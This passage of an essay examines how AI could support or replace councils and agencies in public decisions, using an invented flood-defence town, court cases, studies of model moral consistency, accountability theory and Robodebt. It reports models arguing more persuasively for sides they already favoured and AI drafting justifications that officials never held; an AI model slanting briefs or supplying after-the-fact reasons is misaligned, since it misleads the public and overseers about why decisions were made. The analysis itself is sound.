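The council can counter selective facts and slanted wording fairly well by asking for a case for and against every plan. The brief for the wall will mention the 200 households that appear only in an annex to the brief for retreat. This doesn't help with a plan that nobody has thought of, so the council should ask for missing options before it commissions any arguments.

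The briefs may also be unequally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured before the debate. If that holds for planning questions, six briefs from one model will give one plan an advantage that no reader can see. Using several models would help only if they favour different plans.

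The number of claims to check is a further problem. A council comparing three plans would need six briefs, one for and one against each plan. If each brief contained 37 checkable claims, as the AI's conversations did, the council would have 222 claims to verify, which would take 18.5 hours at five minutes each. A limit of 12 claims per brief would cut this to six hours and stop a plan from winning because its brief was longer. Supporters of each plan could then correct its brief, since they know which reason matters most to them and an AI draft can only be a guess at it.

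It is unclear whether opposing briefs cancel each other out. Participants in Hackenburg's study each faced one persuader at a time, and a reader who gets six persuasive briefs might form a balanced view, become confused or be swayed by the last one.

### Reasons before and after the decision

A model can write arguments after a vote as easily as before it. A reason led to a decision if losing that reason would have changed the decision, or at least reopened it. If the council chose the wall because it believed that retreat would cost too much, a lower estimate for retreat should make it reconsider. But if it chose the wall because a councillor's brother builds walls, and a model then wrote the argument about cost, a lower estimate would only lead the council to ask for a different argument.

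Under American law, courts judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), when it reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, that denied a utility company's managers the full benefit of shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. The commission had relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, which the Court found did not support the order. The government's lawyers offered better reasons based on the commission's own expertise, but the Court refused to consider them because the commission had not given those reasons in its order.

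The commission then reached the same result again, with reasons based on its own experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The *Chenery* rule requires the agency itself to give its reasons at the time of the decision, but it does not require courts to check whether those reasons produced the decision. The Court came closer to checking this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary had said that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. His officials' emails and memos showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a justification later. That evidence allowed the Court to reject his explanation as contrived.

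AI drafting could make such a trail much thinner. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that Gemini produced a draft notice of a proposed rule in minutes at a demonstration in December 2025, though such drafts often lacked text that the law requires. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

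A polished AI-written justification is more troubling than missing legal text, which reviewers can find and newer models can fix. An agency that publishes AI-written reasons together with a rule has given them on time and in its own name, so it appears to satisfy *Chenery* even if no official had those reasons in mind. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned Stokel-Walker that courts can strike down rules as "arbitrary and capricious" when agencies skip required procedures, and that errors in AI-assisted drafting are not always obvious. The threat of losing in court restrains careless agencies more than it restrains agencies that publish reasons their officials never held.

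New Zealand has tested a more modest use, in which AI drafts notes explaining each clause of a bill. Readers can check a description of what a clause does against the clause itself, but they have no similar text for checking a claim about why officials wanted the clause.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, with its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. A court could then see which model an agency had used and how well the agency had tested it. The court would also need the dated prompts to find out whether the decision came before the reasons, because a request to compare three plans leaves a different record from a request to justify one already chosen. The agency might have no record of the second kind of request if the official made it on a private phone.

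### What free reasons are worth

When reasons took weeks to write, a thorough statement of them was some evidence that somebody had thought about the decision. Suppose that half of a government's decisions are careful and half are hasty, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the hasty ones come with a thorough statement. A reader who sees such a statement can be 75% confident that the decision was careful (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If AI raises both figures to 95%, her confidence falls to 50%, the same as before she read the statement. The statements are better on average, but a thorough one is no longer evidence that the decision was careful.

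Officials also lose a check on their own reasoning when a model drafts for them, because it fills gaps in the argument before they notice them. An official who tries to write down for herself why the wall is better than retreat may discover that she can't, and change her mind.

Objections are becoming just as easy to produce. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School told Stokel-Walker that a British AI tool already helps people object to planning applications. A planning office could end up using a model to answer objections that another model wrote, without anyone on either side having considered the arguments.

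Published reasons still have two uses that don't depend on the effort of writing them. Opponents can test them, and AI makes testing easier as well. They can also commit the council to a standard that others can apply. If the council says it chose retreat because it expects retreat to avert four more deaths than the wall, and because it would accept up to 60 displacements for each, anyone can work out how far the gap would have to shrink before the council should reconsider. A model could write that sentence in a second, but the council would take a risk by publishing it, because a new flood survey could show that the council's own reasons now favour the wall.

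## Choosing among competing goods

The council now has evidence, forecasts and arguments, but it still has to choose between the wall and retreat. People give three reasons for leaving this choice to humans: some goods have no common measure, AI systems lack the competence to weigh them, and even a competent system would have no authority to bind the town. Better AI would weaken only the second reason.

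### Goods without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no formula ranks them in every case. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described a sign that two options lack a common measure. Suppose a councillor can't say whether the wall or retreat is better, and engineers then report that retreat would avert 13 deaths, not 12. If the two plans had been equally good, this improvement would make retreat better. If she still can't say which is better, the plans were not equal, and neither was better than the other.

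Her hesitation fits the earlier arithmetic if she accepts a range of rates instead of a single one. Suppose she considers any rate from 30 to 70 displacements per death defensible. The switching rate is 50 at 12 deaths averted and 40 at 13. Both lie inside her range, so the range does not settle the choice. At 15 deaths averted, the switching rate falls to about 29, which is below her range, so retreat is better at every rate she accepts.

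The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that the options in a hard choice can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When options are on a par, the reasons do not settle which one to choose, and a person can choose by committing to one of them. A council that commits to retreat from the river partly decides what kind of place the town will be, and it would then be odd for the same council to approve new houses on the riverside.

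Not everyone accepts this account. The councillor may have an exact rate without knowing it, or "better" may be a vague word, like "bald". But even if Chang is right, software could still have a role. A program can work with a range of rates and report that the range leaves the choice open. It can also record the town's commitment and apply it to later planning applications. It could even pick a plan at random, which would be no less rational than any other pick if the reasons don't settle the choice. But a random pick by a program would not commit the town, because only somebody entitled to act for the town can do that. The argument from incommensurability therefore depends on the argument from authority. It also applies only to close cases, since nobody needs to commit to anything to reject a plan that is worse in every respect.

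### Competence

A system shows good moral performance if it gives acceptable answers to moral questions, but it is morally competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that matter. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that current tests do not prove competence. They want better tests before anyone relies on a model to decide, for example, who receives an organ transplant.

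*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five models meet a minimal condition for ranking wrongs by how bad they are, which is consistency across any three of them. For example, if betraying a friend is worse than cheating, and cheating is worse than disobeying a parent, then betrayal must be worse than disobedience. The researchers gave the models pairs of short scenes, each violating a different moral principle, and measured how likely each model was to call each scene the worse one. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

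In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking under a weak test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only eight sets passed a strict test that raised the threshold to 90%. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with ten sets passing the weak test and six the strict one. Swapping the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

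Averaging hid the problem. Once the researchers had averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. Yet for three of those models, the researchers stress, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Share of answers | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
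|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 70% | 55% |

In the original order, the model rated A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Reversing the order reversed each of these comparisons, so the ratings were still circular. Averaging the answers gives a consistent ranking of A, B, C, which the model followed in neither case. A ministry that tested a model only on its average answers would misjudge how the model would treat the next applicant.

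Models were more stable in other tests, depending on what the researchers changed. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models changed their decisions on clinical cases less than 9% of the time when the researchers reworded the cases, a rate statistically no different from asking the same question again. Reversing the patient's wishes changed the decisions far more often, as it should. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements of everyday disputes from four older models. Surface changes to the wording flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while telling the same dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%. If the same were true of the town's case, a model's advice might depend on whether a relocated family or a drowned man's family told the story.

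Developers can train some of this inconsistency away without improving the judgement behind it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training cut from 14.3% to 6.6% the share of verdicts that flipped when the options swapped places. The model still sided with whoever told the story 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. Without training, putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt lowered both rates more, to 2.1% and 26.8%.

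These studies test whether a model's choices are consistent, while *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how good the choices are. Twenty models each assigned paid tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, which answered questions and solved mathematics problems. Giving work to the most able recipients raised the return on cost, while spreading it around raised equality. The score multiplied equality by return, much like one of the measures in the AI Economist.

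Most models favoured output, even when this produced severe inequality. The best of the 20 models scored 30.1, and GPT-5 came last with 18.0. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the models, and always giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, higher than all of them. Models distributed tasks more equally when the prompt included threats or temptations, and less equally when it limited the length of their answers.

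The shifts under pressure are a defect. The ranking is harder to interpret because its scoring builds in the value choice it is supposed to test. Kimi-K2 would come first on equality alone, and Hunyuan-TurboS on return alone. Grok-4 was the second most equal allocator but came 16th because its returns were so low. A low-scoring model may be a poor allocator, or it may weigh equality and return differently from the researchers.

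The evidence is strong enough to reject letting any of the tested models choose between the wall and retreat without instructions on how to weigh the competing goods, but not to support a permanent ban. Wasson and colleagues ran their models without step-by-step reasoning, which can change the answers, and they point out that people also reverse moral choices when the framing or order changes. A system also needs only arithmetic, not moral competence, to apply a rate that the council has already chosen.

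### Descriptions and evaluations

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, would restrict machines to descriptions. Under this rule, a camera system may label a man "solitary" and "loitering", which Robbins counts as descriptions. It should not label him "bad", which only condemns him, or "suspicious", which both describes and condemns him. A person would decide whether the man is suspicious. That person can check the grounds for the label, and has to answer for it if the only real ground was the man's race.

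His later article, *What machines shouldn't do*, gives four reasons for the rule. Nobody can measure how effective a machine's evaluations are. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. They should not be in a position to change people's values. Current AI also can't supply the considerations that would justify a verdict.

The last reason needs restating for language models, which readily justify their verdicts, though the justifications they give may have played no part in producing those verdicts. The point about measurement is stronger. A tester can check how often a system and a police officer agree on what is "suspicious", but this measures only how well the system imitates the officer, who may be wrong.

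The rule is useful as design advice. Software for the town could report that a house flooded four times in 20 years and that protecting it would cost £90,000, instead of labelling it "not worth protecting". A resident could then dispute the count or the cost separately. The rule is less reliable as a boundary, because descriptions can imply judgements. "Loitering" can describe the same behaviour as "waiting", but it suggests that the person has no good reason to be there. Leaving out facts can also push the reader towards a verdict, as when a system reports that a man is alone but not that he is standing at a bus stop. Any yes-or-no description also needs a threshold, and so raises the problem of inductive risk that the pathologists faced with their slides.

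### Authority

The councillors can decide for everyone in the town how to weigh deaths against homes because residents elected them, can argue with them in public and can replace them. An economist who moves to the town lacks that authority, even if she has better judgement than any councillor. On this view, the people bound by a choice must be able to make it, or at least contest it, regardless of how good the choice is.

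Engin and colleagues define a "non-delegable core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. Authorisation is a relationship between people, so authority cannot be traced to anyone if the chain ends in a program.

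They answer three objections. The first is that people already decide by writing the rules a system follows. They reply that rules can't cover unforeseen circumstances, which are what the core is about. The second is that one AI could oversee another. They reply that this adds a link to the chain of oversight but still doesn't put a person at the end of it. The third is that algorithms can be more consistent, and easier to inspect and contest, than the officials they replace. They concede this, but say that these advantages improve the output without settling who is responsible for it.

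The reply about unforeseen circumstances works for only one of the four criteria. A fine for late payment of a local tax is coercive, but a council can specify it fully in advance, and it is unclear what a clerk would add by being present each time. Read literally, the criteria would put every such fine in the core. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work, so the core works better as a list of warning signs than as a rule. Having a person present is not sufficient either. If an unelected official approved retreat without the council's consent, a person would have decided, but the town could still complain that the official lacked the authority.

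The authority to choose among competing goods has to come from a person and from the right level of government. Suppose a national ministry gives every council free planning software that treats 80 displacements as equal to one death. If the law leaves relocation to local government, the ministry has made a choice that belongs to each council, even if elected ministers approved the rate.

Such software would also be a good example of what Caputo calls values laundering. Residents would see a recommendation to retreat and perhaps a score, but not the rate of 80 that produced it. They might dispute the flood model for months without finding the number they object to. Critics have made the same charge against human scientific advisers, as Caputo notes, so having an expert present the result would not prevent the problem. Publishing the rate would help because it would show residents that somebody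 made a choice and where to challenge it.

### The case for delegating more

Defenders of automation point to flaws in human decision-making. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list fatigue, loss aversion, racial bias and favouring evidence that confirms existing beliefs, among others. Criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race, and the success of a disability benefits claim depends markedly on which official handles it. Groups tend to exaggerate biases their members share and to suppress dissent, so committees do not solve the problem. An algorithm would apply one rule to everyone and, as Caputo also argues, might be easier to correct.

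They judge a tool by whether it improves on current practice, and some of the gains they cite are large. In a study of bail, an algorithm that predicted who would offend could have reduced jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime, or reduced crime substantially with no rise in jailing. Someone who cares only about jailing and crime has no reason to prefer the old system. But somebody must still decide whether to use the gain to jail fewer people, reduce crime or do some of each, and the algorithm's accuracy has no bearing on that choice.

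Coglianese and Lai make clear goals a condition of using machine learning at all, because the software needs a mathematical objective. An agency that wants fairness has to specify, for example, how much accuracy it would give up to make outcomes more proportionate between racial groups, and it needs guidance from statute and the public to do so. They regard this precision as an advantage. American courts have allowed Congress to delegate power with instructions as loose as serving the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and a formula gives the public a much clearer standard for holding an agency to account.

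Older machine learning could not run until somebody had chosen how much weight to give each competing good, so it forced officials to be precise. Agencies that use language models can easily lose that advantage, because a chatbot told only to be fair will produce an answer using weights that nobody chose. Officials now have to insist on that precision themselves.

Systems could also learn the weights from the public. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had people play an investment game in which players began with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a shared pot. An AI system designed a rule for sharing out the proceeds that was meant to win the players' votes. Its rule took account of each player's contribution relative to their starting sum, which favoured poorer players and penalised free riders. A majority preferred it to several standard rules, including equal shares.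 The voters had played under the rules they judged, which makes the result more informative than a survey. But the researchers had chosen winning a majority as the aim, and a rule can win a majority by treating a minority badly. They said they were not proposing government by AI.

The boldest argument for delegation relies on a hypothetical system that understands what the public wants and pursues it without fatigue, personal ambition or obligations to donors. Caputo suggests that truly aligning AI with the public good would reduce the need for oversight. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) describes a related position, the "Better Decision Argument", which holds that people have a right to a better decision but not to one made by a human.

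That argument is strong for a benefits claim with a correct answer, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a tired official gains little from the official being human. It is weaker for the choice between the wall and retreat, because people disagree about what makes one decision better than another. Calling a system aligned with the public good assumes that someone has settled how many homes a life is worth. The system might instead defer to what residents currently want, but it would need a way to combine their wishes, and they would need a way to tell it when they change their minds. Engin and colleagues add that a decision taken now can bind people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Later voters cannot undo the demolition of a street, for example.

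### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "futarchy", a system that separates value judgements from factual ones by having people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In the system, which he first set out around 2000, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law if market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

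Suppose the town's council votes to count each flood death as equal to 60 displaced households. It creates a security that will pay £1,000 in 20 years, minus £60 for each flood death and £1 for each displaced household. One market trades the security on the condition that the town builds the wall, and another on the condition that it retreats. When the town picks a plan, traders in the other market get their money back. If traders expect ten deaths behind the wall, and six deaths and 200 displacements with retreat, then, ignoring interest, the prices are:

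| Council's vote | Price if wall | Price if retreat | Plan adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 displacements per death | £400 | £440 | Retreat |
| 40 displacements per death | £600 | £560 | Wall |

The traders' beliefs are the same in both rows, so the vote on values decides the plan. The design also rewards people for correcting mistaken forecasts, which could have helped the British probation reform.

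One objection to the betting is that market prices, like the forecasts described earlier, reflect the circumstances in which the town would adopt a plan as well as the plan's own effects. Letting a lottery decide a small share of cases would help, but the town would then sometimes adopt a worse plan. A landowner could also try to move the price by betting heavily on the wall. Hanson replies that better-informed traders could then profit by betting against her, which is plausible in a busy market but less so in a small town's market that pays out in 20 years.

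The vote on values causes more serious problems. Anything the formula omits, such as access to the river, counts for nothing, however much residents care about it. Officials could lower the displacement figure by no longer counting households that moved "voluntarily". People often learn what they value by facing a particular choice, so a resident who accepted 60 displacements per death in the abstract may reconsider after seeing the list of streets. Hanson's system could allow another vote on the formula, but if residents revise it whenever they dislike the winning plan, they are voting on the plans themselves.

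Replacing the traders with an AI forecaster would not resolve any of the objections about values. It might make them more pressing, because a cheap forecaster would let the town use the same formula for many more decisions.

### Why combining votes leaves a choice

Software might avoid imposing its own weights by combining everyone's preferences. Suppose the three councillors who accept 15, 60 and 150 displacements per death each rank the three plans from the earlier brief: the wall, retreat, and the mixed plan that moves only the 40 most exposed households. The third councillor still puts retreat first, but she now ranks the mixed plan last because it would split up neighbours who could otherwise stay or leave together.

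| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15) | Wall | Mixed plan | Retreat |
| B (60) | Mixed plan | Retreat | Wall |
| C (150) | Retreat | Wall | Mixed plan |

On a council of three, A and C prefer the wall to the mixed plan, A and B prefer the mixed plan to retreat, and B and C prefer retreat to the wall. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever plan the council adopts, two of its members would prefer the same alternative.

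If the council votes on two plans and then pits the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. Starting with the wall against the mixed plan, for example, leads to retreat. Software that set the order of the votes would therefore choose the plan without recommending one. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't settle the choice, because every plan gets three points.

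The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this is not a fault of majority voting alone. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet three modest conditions together:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
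- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Coglianese and Lai mention such cycles among the weaknesses of human groups. But the theorem is about rules for combining rankings, so it applies equally to a rule that an AI system carries out or invents.

There are ways round it. Preferences may happen to fall into a convenient pattern. When the councillors cared only about deaths and displacements, for example, the mixed plan lay between the other two and beat both. The council can also drop the second condition, as points systems do, but then adding or removing a plan that has no chance of winning can change which plan wins. Or it can ask for marks instead of rankings, to capture how strongly people feel, but it must then assume that one person's mark of eight means the same as another's and that nobody exaggerates. A program could run all these rules in a second, but choosing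 among them is a value judgement, as it was with the Habermas Machine.

### Small value choices in routine work

Even if value choices belong to people, some have to be delegated. In a single relocation scheme, staff must decide which household to visit first, how long to wait for a missing form, how many times to telephone before closing a file, and when to pay for an interpreter. Each of these decisions trades one person's interest against another's or against public money. If each of 200 households raises 15 such questions, settling all 3,000 in council meetings at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

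Councils have always left value choices to officials, who settle many of them by habit. Coglianese and Lai give the example of a postal service that might accept a few more wrongly sorted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, a trade-off nobody would accept so easily in safety checks on oil rigs. A ban on delegating value choices to software would stop the postal service from setting its sorting machine. A strict reading of Robbins's rule would also stop the relocation office from using software to mark a case as urgent.

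Engin and colleagues argue that decisions that look acceptable individually can steadily disadvantage a group over millions of cases, and that no single appeal would reveal the pattern. If the relocation software closes files after two unanswered calls, for example, people who work night shifts may lose their places. To catch such patterns, Engin and colleagues call for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct what it finds, rather than a person in each decision. In the town, this might mean a monthly count of closed files by street and type of household.

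### Which choices to reserve

The remaining problem is to tell the relocation office's telephone calls from the choice between wall and retreat. Four tests are in circulation. One reserves choices with high stakes, another those that nobody can reverse, and a third those on which people disagree about values. The last asks whether somebody with authority has already set the weights in public. They often give different answers:

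| Choice in the invented town | High stakes? | Hard to reverse? | Disagreement about values? | Weights publicly set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which crews clear drains | No | No | Little | No |
| Sounding the flood siren at a published threshold | Yes | Yes, if people drown | Little | Yes |
| Paying a household from a published scale | Yes, for the household | No, given an appeal | Some | Yes |
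| Whether tenants receive as much as owners | Yes | Partly | Strong | No |
| Wall or retreat | Yes | Yes | Strong | No |

Stakes alone are a poor guide to which decisions to delegate. The siren involves more lives than any other routine decision in the town, which is why the council might let a system sound it at three in the morning without waking an official. Coglianese and Lai use stakes, together with how far the system overrides human decisions, mainly to predict when automation will cause controversy and need careful public justification, and the test works well for that purpose. High stakes call for more testing and a better way to appeal, whether a person or a system decides.

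Reversibility is a better test, because residents have a real chance to contest a mistake that the town can correct next year. The siren example is a problem for this test too, because the harm from waiting can also be irreversible. The test is most useful when delay does little harm, as with demolition, and there it supports requiring a deliberate human decision even when a published rule seems to give the answer.

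Disagreement is the criterion that comes closest to the reason for reserving a choice for human judgement. Caputo uses it to identify questions on which reasonable people differ even if the scientists agree. But silence can be mistaken for agreement. For example, nobody objected to the two-call rule, perhaps because the night workers never heard of it.

Under the test of publicly set weights, a system may use a scale to pay a household but may not write the scale. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes a similar idea from American administrative law, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. His example is the level of risk at which an AI company must examine a new system thoroughly. Under clear guidance and with public participation, an AI could do the research and propose the threshold, but an accountable person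 might still have to accept or reject it. Published weights can become outdated or fail to fit an unforeseen case, such as a family living on a houseboat. The scheme therefore needs a way to send such cases to a person and a date by which the council must vote on the weights again.

For large choices, the council can combine the last two tests with the switching rate. Analysts collect the rates that people in the town hold, then check whether the recommended plan changes anywhere in that range. It changes when the rates are 15, 60 and 150 and the switching rate is 50, so the council must choose. If a new survey showed that retreat would avert 24 deaths instead of 12, the switching rate would fall to 12.5, and all three councillors would prefer retreat to the wall. They would still disagree about values, but their disagreement would no longer affect that comparison. But the result depends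 on whose rates the analysts collect. A resident who would accept only five displacements per death averted would still want the wall, and if nobody asked her, the analysts would wrongly report that everyone agreed.

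## Owning the outcome

Suppose the council votes for retreat, and its relocation software wrongly rejects a family's payment claim. The family can't afford to move, and the next flood ruins their home. Most people would say somebody should own the mistake, but owning a mistake has at least six parts, which can fall to different people.

| Part of ownership | In the invented town | What software could do |
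|---|---|---|
| Causing the result | The software rejects the claim under rules that staff wrote | Cause it |
| Holding the office | The head of housing is in charge of relocation | Nothing, unless the law let software hold office |
| Explaining the decision | Somebody tells the family and the council why the claim failed | Keep the record, draft an explanation, answer questions |
| Compensating the injured | The council pays for the damage | Calculate and send the payment, with other people's money |
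| Being punished or removed | The head of housing loses the job | Stop running, which is no known loss to the software |
| Putting things right | Staff correct the rule and reopen similar claims | Find the similar claims and test the new rule |

A minister may resign over a junior official's error because of the office they hold, even though they did not cause the result. An insurer can compensate a family harmed by a software mistake without being at fault. That software may even be the best tool for finding other families with the same problem.

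Software is also good at recording the facts it used, the rule it applied and who last changed that rule. Such a record is more reliable than an official's memory or an explanation that a language model writes afterwards.

### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the relocation software's code would not make the council accountable in this sense, because nobody would have to answer questions about it. Consulting residents beforehand would not either, because the council would not yet have done anything to justify.

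Bovens counts informal consequences, such as a damaged reputation or the discomfort of explaining a failure on television, as well as formal ones like fines and dismissal. He requires only that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is just providing information.

Even if the software itself were treated as the actor, a council committee would still need to question people, including the developer. A chatbot could appear before the committee, describe how it handled the claim and answer questions. The committee could condemn it and have it switched off, which might satisfy the wording of the definition. But Bovens also notes that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and change their behaviour in advance. A head of housing who might lose her job has a reason to test the software before any family complains. A developer could train the software to avoid whatever committees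 tend to condemn, and it might then make fewer mistakes, but the committee would still be influencing it through the developer.

Forums often struggle to find the right person to hold to account, because many people contribute to one decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the official at the top, or every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest, but it requires evidence of who did what. Buying software adds more contributors, such as the supplier and whoever set the rules. A good log could make the fairest method easier to apply, if it also records what the people did.

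### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for a machine's behaviour. But if the machine learns, they can't in principle predict what it will do, and he argues that it is unfair to blame people for what they can't predict. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

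One reply is that people who use a system as an instrument remain responsible because they chose to use it. Suppose tests show that the relocation software wrongly rejects 3% of eligible households. The council can then expect the software to wrongly reject about six of the 200 eligible households, though nobody can predict which ones. It can therefore answer for accepting that error rate and for whether it gave those families a quick appeal. If the council ran no tests, it can answer for that too. This reply covers most ordinary failures, but not those that reasonable tests would have missed.

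Another reply is that institutions can assign responsibility in advance. The council can name an owner before the software goes live, and the law can require whoever operates a system to pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful. Many legal systems treat the keepers of dangerous animals this way. Such rules can ensure that somebody pays the family and corrects the fault. They can't make a careful person guilty, so perhaps nobody deserves punishment for an unforeseeable failure. That is uncomfortable for the family, but it is also true of many accidents that don't involve software. The greater danger is that officials will call a failure unforeseeable when they could have foreseen it.

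### Could a system own a decision as a company does?

The law also holds companies liable for harm, although it cannot imprison them. Bovens notes that most Western countries hold organisations liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law. Public bodies are usually exempt from criminal liability, but when he wrote, Norway, Denmark and Ireland allowed it for both central and local government. If the law can treat an organisation as a responsible actor, perhaps it could treat an AI system as one.

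If parliament made the relocation software a legal person and its supplier gave it a fund of £1 million, a family could sue the software and collect damages, so this part of the comparison works. But if the software caused £3 million of damage, its victims would recover only a third of their losses, while the supplier would keep its profits. Parliament could require a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but the money would still come from the supplier or the council.

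Fining a company differs from fining software because a company acts through people who can lose something and who have the power to change what it does. The shareholders lose money and can replace the directors, who can lose their jobs and, for their own crimes, go to prison. Software would need such people too, and once the law has named them, calling the software the owner of the outcome adds little.

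An AI system might one day have interests of its own, and so something to lose, which would weaken the argument about punishment. Even then, the town would need a way to remove the system, and the system would lack the democratic authority to decide for residents.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person as the owner can also misplace blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can be blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

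One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose of the plane, which made it stall, when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

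American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. But Airbus, the manufacturer, knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. American regulations have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computer controls.

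Elish doesn't claim that operators in such cases do nothing wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. Operators don't always get the blame, either. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common crumple zones are.

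Her most recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

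An official who approves software decisions can end up in the same position. Suppose a housing officer must sign 240 relocation decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can check 32 and must sign the other 208 unread or let them pile up. If a decision she signed unread ruins a family, her signature will make it look as though she made it. To own these decisions, she would need to know how the software works and where it tends to fail, have time to check its decisions, and be able to refuse without damaging her career. If she lacks any of these, the mistake belongs more to the person who set her workload.

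### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way, because several people with the power to refuse had been warned. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for welfare overpayments dating back to 2010. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used income averaging, which took the total earnings on a person's tax record and assumed they had come in evenly over the year.

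In a simplified example, a student earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives a benefit of A$400 in each. She finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 reduces it to zero. The government therefore claims back all 13 payments, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

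Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady incomes. But many people on benefits don't work standard hours, and students' academic year doesn't match the tax year, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove the calculation wrong.

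### Who knew

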